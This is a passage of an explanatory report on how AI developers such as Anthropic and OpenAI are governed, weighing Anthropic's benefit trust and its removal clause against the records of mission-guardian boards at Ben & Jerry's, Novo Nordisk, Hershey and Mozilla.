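- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on them.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on them, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
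- A supermajority of shareholders could impose them on the trustees. The required majority would grow over time.

Critics call the third route a kill switch. Fortune (2026) described it as still in force in June 2026, when Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing.

Anthropic's 2023 announcement did not give the size of the majority needed to change the trust's powers. AI Lab Watch found part of the answer in an earlier version of the charter. Until a year after the trust's final phase-in, one way to change those powers required separate majorities of different groups, including the founders' voting shares and the preferred shares from the 2021 round, so investors using that route would have needed the founders' help.

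The charter in force in October 2026, by contrast, had no provision for overriding the trust, according to loops, and required the trust's consent to convert its share into ordinary stock. Loops concluded that any removal clause must be in the trust agreement, the private document that sets out the trustees' powers and duties. Delaware law makes this likely, because a charter change has to start with the board and normally needs a separate vote of any class of shares whose rights it would damage. A clause meant to work against the trustees' wishes would be much easier to use if their own agreement bound them to it.

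Some power to overrule the trust remained after the listing. Mowshowitz, who read the October filing closely, concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule it. This could refer to the employee vote on the designated director, a broader power to change the trust, or both. According to the filing's cover, the trust "generally" has authority over its four directors, which leaves room for exceptions. A broader removal clause probably remains in some form, but the evidence is indirect, and these accounts don't make clear its wording or the majority it requires.

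The founders' new share would make such a clause much harder for outside investors to use. If the clause counts votes the same way as other shareholder votes, investors could reach at most 49.9% without the founders. If the founders joined them, a 75% majority would require about half of the Class A votes, and an 85% majority about 70%. The clause would then threaten the trust mainly if the founders and a large group of investors both wanted to get rid of it.

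That could still happen in the cases that matter most, because founders and investors both own shares and could lose money if the trust's directors held back a profitable model.

### Documents outside public view

In early October 2026, the trust agreement was still private, as was a voting agreement between the trust and other shareholders that might restrict whom the trust can elect. A third private document, the investors' rights agreement, probably gives extra powers to the director whom preferred shareholders elected before the listing. Loops argued that Anthropic should publish the first two because the public has an interest in who governs increasingly capable AI.

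The Wall Street Journal made a similar complaint later that month. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of the Journal's report, calls the trust opaque and says Anthropic had not disclosed the rules that govern it.

Anthropic published much more a few days later in a prospectus with 33 exhibits. The prospectus describes how trustees take and leave office, the powers of the five share classes and when the founders' share ends. But this is a summary, and the exact wording of the trust agreement would determine whether the trustees have to obey a shareholder vote, who can call one and whether a court could review it.

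### Too strong, too weak or too secret?

Morley and colleagues, who advised Anthropic on the design, present the trust as a "modest experiment" that balances independence against accountability. Their best argument is that nobody has tested anything like it. If trustees with no owners above them proved foolish or corrupt, a company worth more than a trillion dollars would need some way to remove them. Annual terms and the removal clause both allow this.

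Shareholders can also use the same clause to overrule good trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post from before the listing, argues that outsiders cannot judge the trust's strength without knowing how easily shareholders can overrule it. The post also questions who can enforce the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues say that the company can, as can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough.

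The trust serves a purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so someone has to be able to sue if the trustees break the rules. But the only enforcers Morley and colleagues name are the people the trust is supposed to restrain. If the trustees became too friendly with management, neither they nor management would have much reason to complain. Anthropic used a part of Delaware law that covers non-charitable trusts, so the attorney general does not have the supervisory role that helped keep OpenAI's business under its charity's control.

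Shareholders have the opposite worry. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. It also describes its governance as "novel" and devotes a section of its risk disclosures to that governance. These warnings protect Anthropic if disappointed investors sue, so they are not evidence that the trust will sacrifice profits.

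Kevin Frazier, the law professor who called the design "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission but also raises questions about the trustees' independence. Four of the five have since been replaced, but the concern remains because each group of trustees chose the next in consultation with Anthropic. Frazier also found no explicit rule in the prospectus that executives must leave the decision to release a dangerous model to the board, and a board majority is of little use if the directors learn of the decision afterwards.

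Mowshowitz argues more specifically that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current trustees' careers support this. They have run a health charity, a think tank, a central bank and large scientific projects, but none is mainly known for AI safety research, as Christiano was. The trust's directors in October had run large companies or managed their finances. People with that experience may be very good at noticing when a chief executive is hiding something, but they would need outside experts to tell them whether a model's safety tests were adequate.

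### Has the trust ever opposed management?

The trust is not known to have removed a director, blocked a decision or publicly criticised Anthropic's executives. Publicly, it appoints directors and trustees. It also advises the company's leaders on major decisions, but Anthropic does not publish that advice. OpenAI's safety committee has a slightly better public record, since its chair testified that the committee had formally requested two delays.

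The trustees may have changed decisions privately, or they may have had little to object to. Executives might also have dropped plans because they expected the trustees to resist them. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly". Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the company's filings leave it wide freedom to decide how to measure that benefit. Outsiders may therefore not recognise when that point has been reached.

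The long vacancy on Anthropic's board is a small reason for doubt. The trust could have restored its majority by filling one seat, but it left the seat empty between May and late October 2026, while Anthropic rewrote its charter and prepared its listing. Finding a suitable director does take time, though, especially one with no ties to a competitor.

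## What happened when other companies were put under mission guardians?

Anthropic's trust dates from 2023 and OpenAI's present structure from 2025, so older companies offer longer records. In 2000, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's gave mission guardians power over a profit-seeking owner, and the two sides later went to court. A foundation controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and a charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, mostly without such conflicts, but the foundation and the trust depend on the companies' profits to carry out their missions.

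### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and became known for their progressive politics. They sold shares to the public in 1984 but kept control through a dual-class structure. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, according to Fried and Reiter. The consumer-goods company Unilever bought the business in 2000 for $326 million.

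To close the deal, Unilever accepted an unusual board. It filled two of the 11 seats, one of them with the chief executive it appointed. Nine independent directors held the rest. They chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could ask for one of their number to go. The agreement divided power between this board and Unilever:

| Matter | Who had authority |
|---|---|
| The chief executive's job | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
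| Finance and operations | Unilever and the chief executive |
| The company's social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" |
| Licensing of the brand name | The chief executive, but the board could block a use that damaged the brand's integrity |
| Charitable giving | The board |

These powers overlapped. If the directors thought that selling in a particular country betrayed the company's values, they could call the decision a matter of mission and brand, while Unilever could call it operational.

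For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. The board backed ice-cream flavours that celebrated Barack Obama's presidency and promoted action on climate change. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, it objected that the closure would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. If that account is right, the guardians protected people whom an ordinary subsidiary's board might not have protected. But tensions were frequent, and the directors sometimes considered suing.

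### The July 2021 decision on Israel

The businessman Avi Zinger had made Ben & Jerry's under licence in Israel since the late 1980s and sold it both there and in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Around 2014, campaigners began pressing the Ben & Jerry's board to end sales in the settlements. Anuradha Mittal, who also ran the nonprofit Oakland Institute, became chair in 2018, and in July 2020 the board told management to plan an exit from the settlements. But Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger could not stop selling in the settlements while still selling in Israel.

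On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board then told NBC that the announcement did not reflect its position.

Most of the backlash fell on Unilever. More than 30 US states had laws against doing business with or investing in companies that boycott Israel, and at least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever's shares. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the total sold at almost $1 billion. Unilever's share price fell 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months, a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion.

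It is unclear how much of that loss the guardians caused. The pension funds' sales came to less than 1% of Unilever's market value, which was about $150 billion before the fall. Unilever also published disappointing results in the week of the announcement. The six-month figure extends into January 2022, when investors reacted badly to Unilever's failed £50 billion bid for the drugmaker GSK's consumer-health business. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, after the failed bid and the arrival of an activist investor, Nelson Peltz, who had urged him to end the boycott.

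### The 2022 deal and the second lawsuit

Zinger sued to keep the business after the board tried to end his licence, which had 18 months left to run. Sales never stopped, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank indefinitely, under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

The board sued Unilever that July. A judge refused to block the transfer, and the two sides settled in December. Unilever promised $5 million over two years for human rights and humanitarian groups, which Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. In 2023 it also agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers or on other support for them.

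The settlement held for less than two years. Unilever rejected the groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that its refusal was reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of missing payments and blocking statements about Gaza. It later added claims that Unilever had suppressed criticism of Donald Trump and forced out a Ben & Jerry's chief executive who supported the brand's activism. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the executive had resigned voluntarily.

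In June 2025 Unilever also stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year. Unilever said the foundation's trustees had resisted "basic oversight". Greenfield, the co-founder, resigned from Ben & Jerry's that September.

### Events since the 2025 spin-off

Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, in December 2025. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which ended the terms of Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned instead, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board.

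The former directors challenged these changes in court, but on August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the 2000 agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the charity a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over who appoints and removes directors. The directors can still contest the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over the missed payments.

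The 2000 agreement gave the guardians power over the mission but, as the judge read it, did not give them standing to defend most of that power in court. The guardians had operated for more than 20 years before anyone tested this serious gap in the design.

Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors five days later and indicated that it would replace the charity (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Cohen said the company had appointed the directors improperly, and a spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement. The new directors have backgrounds in civil rights, environmental and social justice, economic equity and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). They may prove independent, but knowing what happened to their predecessors could make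 them less willing to challenge the company.

The two sides also disagree about the charity's funding and Magnum's treatment of the brand. In July 2026 the charity warned that it might have to stop operating without its funding, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing the money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Cohen has accused Magnum of destroying the brand by stopping it from criticising Trump. Magnum says Ben & Jerry's remains a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum*).

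Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. In September 2026 Magnum called Mittal "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). No court has decided who is right.

### Fried and Reiter's argument

Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's to warn investors about OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Anthropic. Their argument has five steps:

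1. A company that gives guardians power over investors wants them to benefit society, but nobody can measure that benefit well enough to reward them for it.
2. If investors cannot remove the guardians either, the guardians answer to nobody.
3. Most critics expect such guardians to do too little, because investors, founders and staff with shares will wear them down.
4. Guardians may also do too much. Nothing stops them from taking a drastic step that costs investors a fortune and fails.
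5. The failure may leave the mission worse off than if they had done nothing. Fried and Reiter call this combination of harms "double trouble".

Fried and Reiter find double trouble at both companies where investors could not remove the guardians. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors cost Unilever a great deal and left Zinger with permanent rights. At OpenAI, the directors risked the company's collapse in 2023 by dismissing Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors left. Researchers whom Fried and Reiter describe as especially concerned about safety later left to start rival companies.

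Fried and Reiter therefore favour a clause like Anthropic's that lets investors remove guardians. Guardians will probably avoid extreme decisions if they know that a large majority of shareholders can dismiss them. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the clause also makes guardians more likely to do too little. They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did not adopt guardians at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI.

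Fried and Reiter do not expect another crisis at OpenAI soon, because its present directors are less likely to provoke one. They worry about those directors' successors. Nobody who designed the Ben & Jerry's board in 2000 foresaw a fight over the West Bank two decades later, and OpenAI's board, which chooses its own members, could change just as much.

### How strong is the evidence?

The sample contains only two companies, too few to establish how often such boards fail. It is also not random, since their failures are what made their governance famous. Even in a random sample, two failures out of two would give a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 100% for the failure rate. Fried and Reiter are open about how few cases they have. They searched for other companies with the same conflict between guardians and investors and found only Anthropic, which has a removal clause.

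OpenAI also fits the argument less well than Ben & Jerry's does, because its directors seem to have acted mainly because they distrusted Altman, not to make development slower or safer. Fried and Reiter reply that the directors' motives do not matter because investors and the mission suffered anyway. This is fair about investors, but nobody has measured whether OpenAI became less safe.

The guardian directors at Ben & Jerry's failed to end the sales, but they won promises of at least $25 million for causes they cared about. Fried and Reiter count these payments as a further cost to Unilever. For the directors, the promises were a partial success, though Unilever allegedly did not make all of the payments.

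Fried and Reiter doubt that directors accountable to investors would have caused either crisis. But ordinary companies also provoke political boycotts. In 2023 Anheuser-Busch InBev, which has no mission guardians, lost more than $20 billion in market value in about two months after its Bud Light brand sent a promotional can to a transgender influencer. Unilever's guardians kept it from changing course as quickly as the brewer could, which is a real disadvantage. But a proper test would compare how often such crises occur at companies with and without guardians.

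At Ben & Jerry's, the division of authority may have done as much damage as the lack of accountability. The directors could announce a decision about Israel, but Unilever controlled the staff, money and contracts needed to carry it out. The directors had enough power to start a dispute and embarrass Unilever, but they would have needed full control to let the licence expire and achieve their aim.

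Magnum's new bylaws also raise doubts about the central claim. Fried and Reiter describe the Ben & Jerry's directors as "fully insulated" from investors, yet Magnum forced them out in a few weeks. Fried and Reiter answer that the legality of the removal is disputed and that everyone had treated the directors as irremovable for more than four years. The August 2026 ruling, which came after their paper, weakened the directors' position, and it may turn out that they only seemed secure.

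Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to a dispute that the paper covers, but he does not say which dispute or which side. Most of the argument rests on public documents, so his role is no reason to reject it, but it is a reason to check judgements that favour one party. For example, Fried and Reiter maintain that a position on Israel fell outside the company's "nonpartisan" historical mission. But the same agreement allowed the mission to evolve, and the directors thought their decision was part of it.

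Most importantly for AI, the paper is about risk to investors. Fried and Reiter write in a footnote that they do not know whether having guardians at OpenAI whom investors cannot remove is good for society. A board that occasionally costs shareholders billions could still be worth having if it prevented a disaster even once. The ice-cream case doesn't help weigh those losses against that benefit, because bad decisions at an ice-cream company endanger very few people.

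### Missions that depend on profit

Fried and Reiter exclude several long-lasting companies from their sample because their guardians either have no outside investors to override or have little reason to override them:

| Company | Who controls it | Are there outside investors? | Does the mission conflict with profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation with about 77% of the votes | Yes | Seldom |
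| Hershey | A charitable trust with about 80% of the votes | Yes | Seldom |
| Bosch | A trust with 93% of the votes; a charity owns about 94% of the shares | Almost none | Seldom |
| Patagonia | A trust with all the votes; a nonprofit owns the other shares | No | Sometimes |
| Mozilla | A foundation that owns the whole company | No | Sometimes |

Eldar and Ørberg (2025), in *Is It Really About Purpose?*, distinguish between two reasons for a nonprofit to control a business. Some nonprofits, such as those that control Novo Nordisk and Hershey, want income to spend on good causes. Nonprofits of this kind let their businesses sell beer, medicine or furniture much as any competitor would. Others, traditionally including OpenAI's charity, want the business itself to behave differently.

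In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hwang and Lund (2025) give purpose a larger role. They argue that standard theories cannot explain why nonprofit businesses survive without shareholder control in industries from brewing to AI, and they propose a theory of "purposeful enterprise" instead. If a shared purpose keeps managers disciplined, OpenAI's mission could be an asset to its business. If nonprofit owners instead succeed because they want dividends, their success is not evidence that a board can hold back a profitable product.

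### Novo Nordisk

The Danish company Novo Nordisk makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns roughly 28% of its shares through a holding company but controls about 77% of the votes, according to Silicon Canals. The foundation's charter bars it from selling the shares that carry most of those votes, so nobody can take over the company without the foundation's consent.

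The foundation's first objective is to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research. Its other objectives are to support medical research, diabetes care in Danish hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. It needs the company's dividends to pay for these causes. If Novo Nordisk gave up $1 billion that it would otherwise have paid to shareholders, the foundation would lose about $280 million for its grants.

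Foundation control does not seem to have made Novo Nordisk's prices unusually low. In March 2023 the company announced cuts of up to 75% in the US list prices of some insulins. Eli Lilly, an ordinary American company, had announced cuts of 70% two weeks earlier, and the French drugmaker Sanofi announced a 78% cut two days later. All three faced the same political pressure and changes to US drug rebates.

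The foundation can act forcefully when it thinks the business is in trouble. By May 2025 Novo Nordisk's shares had lost more than half their value in a year as Eli Lilly won customers for its own weight-loss drugs. The company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once run the company, began attending board meetings as an observer.

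In October the company's chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors announced that they would leave as well. They had proposed adding some new directors and keeping some current ones for continuity, but the foundation wanted faster and more extensive change. Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair on November 14, though the foundation's 77% of the votes was enough to decide the election on its own.

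Novo Nordisk's foundation acted as a determined private owner might have, replacing most of the independent directors within a month of the dispute becoming public. Staff and suppliers kept working. When OpenAI's charity tried to change the company's leadership in 2023, the attempt failed in five days. Novo Nordisk's foundation had a stronger legal position among shareholders. It was also trying to restore profits, so staff with shares had much less reason to resist.

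The upheaval had drawbacks, however. Seven experienced directors left at once, and Sørensen, the foundation's chair, became chair of the company he was supposed to oversee. If his strategy fails, the foundation will have to judge its own chair's work.

### Hershey

Milton Hershey left control of his chocolate company to a trust that supports a school for children from poor families in Pennsylvania. The trust chooses all the company's directors. According to Fried and Reiter, the trustees' only duty is to keep money flowing to the trust and its beneficiaries, which normally gives them the same interest as other shareholders.

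In 2002 the trustees decided that the school would be financially safer if they sold the company and spread the money over many investments, because more than half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey shares. Wrigley, the chewing-gum company, offered $12.5 billion. Residents, workers and former students protested because they feared a new owner would close factories in the town of Hershey.

Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale because of the harm it could do to the community. A judge granted a temporary order in early September, and the trustees rejected Wrigley's offer by ten votes to seven later that month. State lawmakers then made it harder for the trust to sell control of the company.

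In a 2008 study, the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff measured how investors reacted. The share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the possible sale and fell to $65 after the trustees abandoned it. After adjusting for movements in the wider market, Klick and Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The trust's share of that loss was roughly $850 million, which it could have spent on educating children.

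The estimate depends on what investors expected at the time. The price rose by about 25%, a normal premium for control, so the rise does not prove that the trust had been running Hershey badly. The estimate also leaves out any harm to the town from factory closures. But if the trustees' duty was to the school, Fisher used his power over charities to protect interests other than the school's.

The Hershey case complicates the argument for relying on attorneys general to protect a charity's mission. An attorney general kept the Hershey trust in control of the company even though the trustees thought that selling would serve the trust's mission better. In OpenAI's case, attorneys general kept a charity in control because its mission concerned what the business did. An attorney general's political incentives could favour preserving control whether or not it helps the mission.

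Putting a company under a trust's control did not guarantee good oversight of the trust. After complaints about trustees' pay and conflicts of interest, a 2016 settlement with the attorney general's office limited future terms to ten years, and several long-serving trustees agreed to leave. Ben & Jerry's had no term limit until Magnum imposed one to remove directors who opposed it. A limit in the original agreement would have brought in new directors without letting the owner choose when.

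### Mozilla

The Mozilla Foundation, a US charity, owns all of Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser. Mozilla's mission is to keep the internet open and accessible. The corporation has no outside investors who could demand higher profits, so it avoids the conflict that Fried and Reiter describe.

Mozilla depends instead on one customer, Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in May 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85% of that came from Google, so Google supplied roughly 77% of the total. By the measure of concentration used for donors, Mozilla scores at least 0.59, slightly higher than OpenAI did in late 2017, when it relied on Elon Musk.

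Google also makes Chrome, Firefox's largest competitor. Mozilla has looked for other customers. It made Yahoo the default search engine for US users in 2014 but returned to Google three years later. Mozilla's dependence on Google became embarrassing when the US government won a case against Google for illegally protecting its search monopoly and asked the court to ban payments for default placement. Muhlheim warned that a ban could put Firefox out of business, which meant a charity devoted to an open internet was defending payments that helped Google keep its dominance in search.

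In September 2025 the judge allowed Google to keep paying but banned exclusive deals. There is no public evidence that Google has used its payments to dictate how Firefox works, but Mozilla understood without being told that it had an interest in keeping them. A charity that owned an AI developer outright could be in the same position if the developer bought nearly all its computing power from one company or sold most of its services to one customer.

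Mozilla has nonetheless survived for more than 20 years with its charity in charge. A founder or investor might have sold it to a larger company long ago. Its independence has preserved an alternative browser, though the browser's market share has fallen to a few per cent.

### Research on foundation-owned companies

Most of the research on foundation-owned companies comes from Denmark, where foundations control Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and many smaller businesses. Standard economic theory predicts that these companies will do badly, because the foundation's directors cannot keep the profits, nobody can buy them out, and they usually choose their own successors.

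In Denmark, the results are better than the theory predicts. In 2004 the economists Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that listed Danish companies controlled by foundations performed at least as well as other listed companies. Results elsewhere are less favourable. In 2020 Joern Block and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies in Germany did worse financially than similar companies with other owners.

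In a 2018 study of Danish companies, Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often, kept the same owners for longer and were more likely to survive than other companies. Supporters of foundation ownership often quote figures from Thomsen's research that put the chance of surviving for 40 years at about 60% for foundation-owned companies and 10% for others.

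That gap probably exaggerates the effect of ownership. Founders usually give a foundation a company that is already successful, so few foundation-owned companies are at risk of failing early. Low debt also helps a company survive, but an ordinary owner could choose that too. Survival is not always good, since a foundation can keep a weak business going when its money would do more good elsewhere.

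Henry Hansmann, who proposed the theory of contract failure, and Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 to learn why some foundations are better owners than others. They published their final analysis in 2021 as *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*. For each company, they measured "managerial distance", or how separate the foundation's leadership was from the company's. One sign of distance is having different people on the two boards.

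Companies at a greater distance from their foundations were more profitable, and the relationship was statistically significant. Hansmann and Thomsen argue that distance makes the foundation's directors think like outside owners. If a company's managers want to buy a struggling competitor, for example, foundation directors who also sit on the company's board may have helped plan the purchase and will find it hard to criticise. Directors who see only the results and the proposal are more likely to ask whether it is worth the price.

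The study is correlational, so successful companies may just be better able to afford separate boards and professional oversight. Danish foundations also operate under a law written for them, and a government authority supervises them and can remove their directors. Most American states have no equivalent, apart from attorneys general with small staffs.

Profit is also a poor measure of whether a company served a social mission. David Schröder and Thomsen have studied foundation-owned companies' ratings on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. Eldar and Ørberg (2025), in *Response*, called the study valuable but questioned how much can be learned about nonprofit control from such ratings. A drugmaker can earn a good rating for cutting its carbon emissions even if its foundation has no influence on which drugs it sells or what they cost.

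OpenAI has very little managerial distance, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic has more, because its trustees appoint other people as directors. If the Danish pattern holds for AI developers, Anthropic's trustees should find it easier to criticise the company's managers. But the foundations in the study mostly wanted their companies to make money, so we can't tell from their record whether the trustees would accept a large loss for safety.

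## Have AI developers of different forms behaved differently?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026) compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, published it on November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. All three developers state nearly the same mission, to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, but their legal forms differ. Google is an ordinary company, Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation (PBC) with a trust, and OpenAI has been a charity, a capped-profit hybrid and a PBC. If legal form shapes behaviour, the three should behave differently.

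Lévesque, who teaches law at Queen's University in Canada, concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market". The reasoning is that developers have to keep raising money to train and run their models, and the people who supply it want a return. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Lévesque argues that investors win under every structure when their interests conflict with the mission. Lévesque's *Coming Soon* (2026), an earlier announcement of the study, predicts that stock-market listings will weaken the mission further, although they also give activist shareholders new ways to press for it.

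This explanation fits OpenAI's history well but Google's less well, because Google paid for DeepMind out of advertising profits for years. Lévesque also claims that developers resolve "any tensions" in favour of money, which a single costly decision in the other direction would refute. A weaker claim, that developers usually favour money, could be true even if legal form matters, since Anthropic might have given up more of its mission without a trust.

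### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies. For the July edition, the institute collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded nine developers in each area, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

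| Developer | Legal form | Overall grade | Score | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | PBC under a charity | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | C | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | Ordinary company | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Ordinary company | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of an ordinary company | D- | 0.87 | D- |
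| xAI | Part of an ordinary company | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary company | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Ordinary company | F | 0.33 | F |

Of the nine developers, the two with mission guardians came first and second. This would happen by chance one time in 36. But the nine also differ in nationality, size and age. Among the five with American owners, the same result would happen by chance one time in ten.

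Legal form also does not explain most of the variation. Google and Meta are both ordinary listed companies whose founders hold most of the votes, yet the gap between them (0.69) is slightly larger than the gap between Anthropic and Google (0.65). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth without changing its legal form.

The ranking is also partly circular, because the experts grade legal structure as one of the indicators. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 edition described Anthropic's governance as "fine-tuned for the ability to handle extreme events". If each letter grade counts at its point value, Anthropic averages 2.55 across all six areas and Google 1.95. Leaving out the whole governance area gives a rough idea of how much the circularity matters. Anthropic then averages 2.46 and Google 2.00, so the lead shrinks by about a quarter. OpenAI stays between them at 2.12.

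Openness may explain more of the ranking. The five developers that answered the institute's survey hold the top five places. Experts can give more credit to a developer that publishes its methods and answers questions. Such openness is good in itself, but it does not show what the developer would do if caution became expensive.

The Index's findings support Lévesque on that question. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits, even though Anthropic has a trust above it, OpenAI has a charity and the other two have neither. The institute also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

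### Decisions with a price

Decisions that could cost a developer money are a better test than published policies. The table lists four.

| Decision | Who explained it in public | Known part of a board, trust or charity | Investors' reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, early 2026 | Dario Amodei | None | Public silence and private efforts to calm the dispute |
| Anthropic delays its next training run, November 2026 | Dario Amodei | None | Shares rose 15.9% that day |
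| OpenAI pauses some training, summer 2026 | Sam Altman | A committee of the charity's directors oversaw the review of the incident behind it | None reported |
| Google holds back a chatbot, 2021 to early 2023 | Google's executives | None | Shares fell when its late rival to ChatGPT made a mistake |

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) describes the dispute as a power struggle between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth.

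The contract was reportedly worth about $200 million (Fortune, 2026), or 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. Investors worried more that the Pentagon would forbid all its contractors to use Anthropic's models, which could have driven away many other customers.

Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that Amodei discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon. Two venture capital firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, also contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration. Anthropic's best-known backers said nothing in public, according to *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up at a meeting with Hegseth.

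The investors seem to have wanted a settlement, but they disagreed about how much harm the dispute could do. None of these reports describes an investor threatening to withhold money or computing power. Anthropic still had its two limits in July, so any investor pressure did not change the outcome.

Scholars disagree about why Anthropic held out. Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, writing for Bloomberg Government, credit its legal design. They argue that because Anthropic exists to develop AI safely and has no parent charity seeking income, its leaders cannot easily defend a troubling contract as a way to pay for good works. Goldblatt credits the leaders' convictions.

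The timing supports Goldblatt's view. When Anthropic refused, directors chosen by the trust apparently did not yet hold a majority on its board. Courts would also almost certainly have let an ordinary company's directors give up 0.6% of revenue to protect its reputation, so Anthropic did not need an unusual legal structure to refuse.

OpenAI's conduct is also a problem for any simple claim about mission guardians. OpenAI has a charity above it, yet it signed a contract with the Pentagon after negotiating over safety limits. Eldar and Ørberg can explain the difference between the two companies, because they think OpenAI's charity now wants income. But their theory uses two categories to explain two companies, so the fit is weak evidence for it.

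Google, an ordinary company, also turned down military work when it gave up its drone-footage contract in 2018, though it later returned to defence work. Anthropic's refusal is less than a year old and did not cover all military use. The Index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an airstrike on a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the model there, but that the use would not have crossed Anthropic's limits because a human made the final decision.

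### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision.

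Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, some of them senior, from building models to safety and security work. That may be the larger sacrifice, because the company is competing for a small number of skilled researchers.

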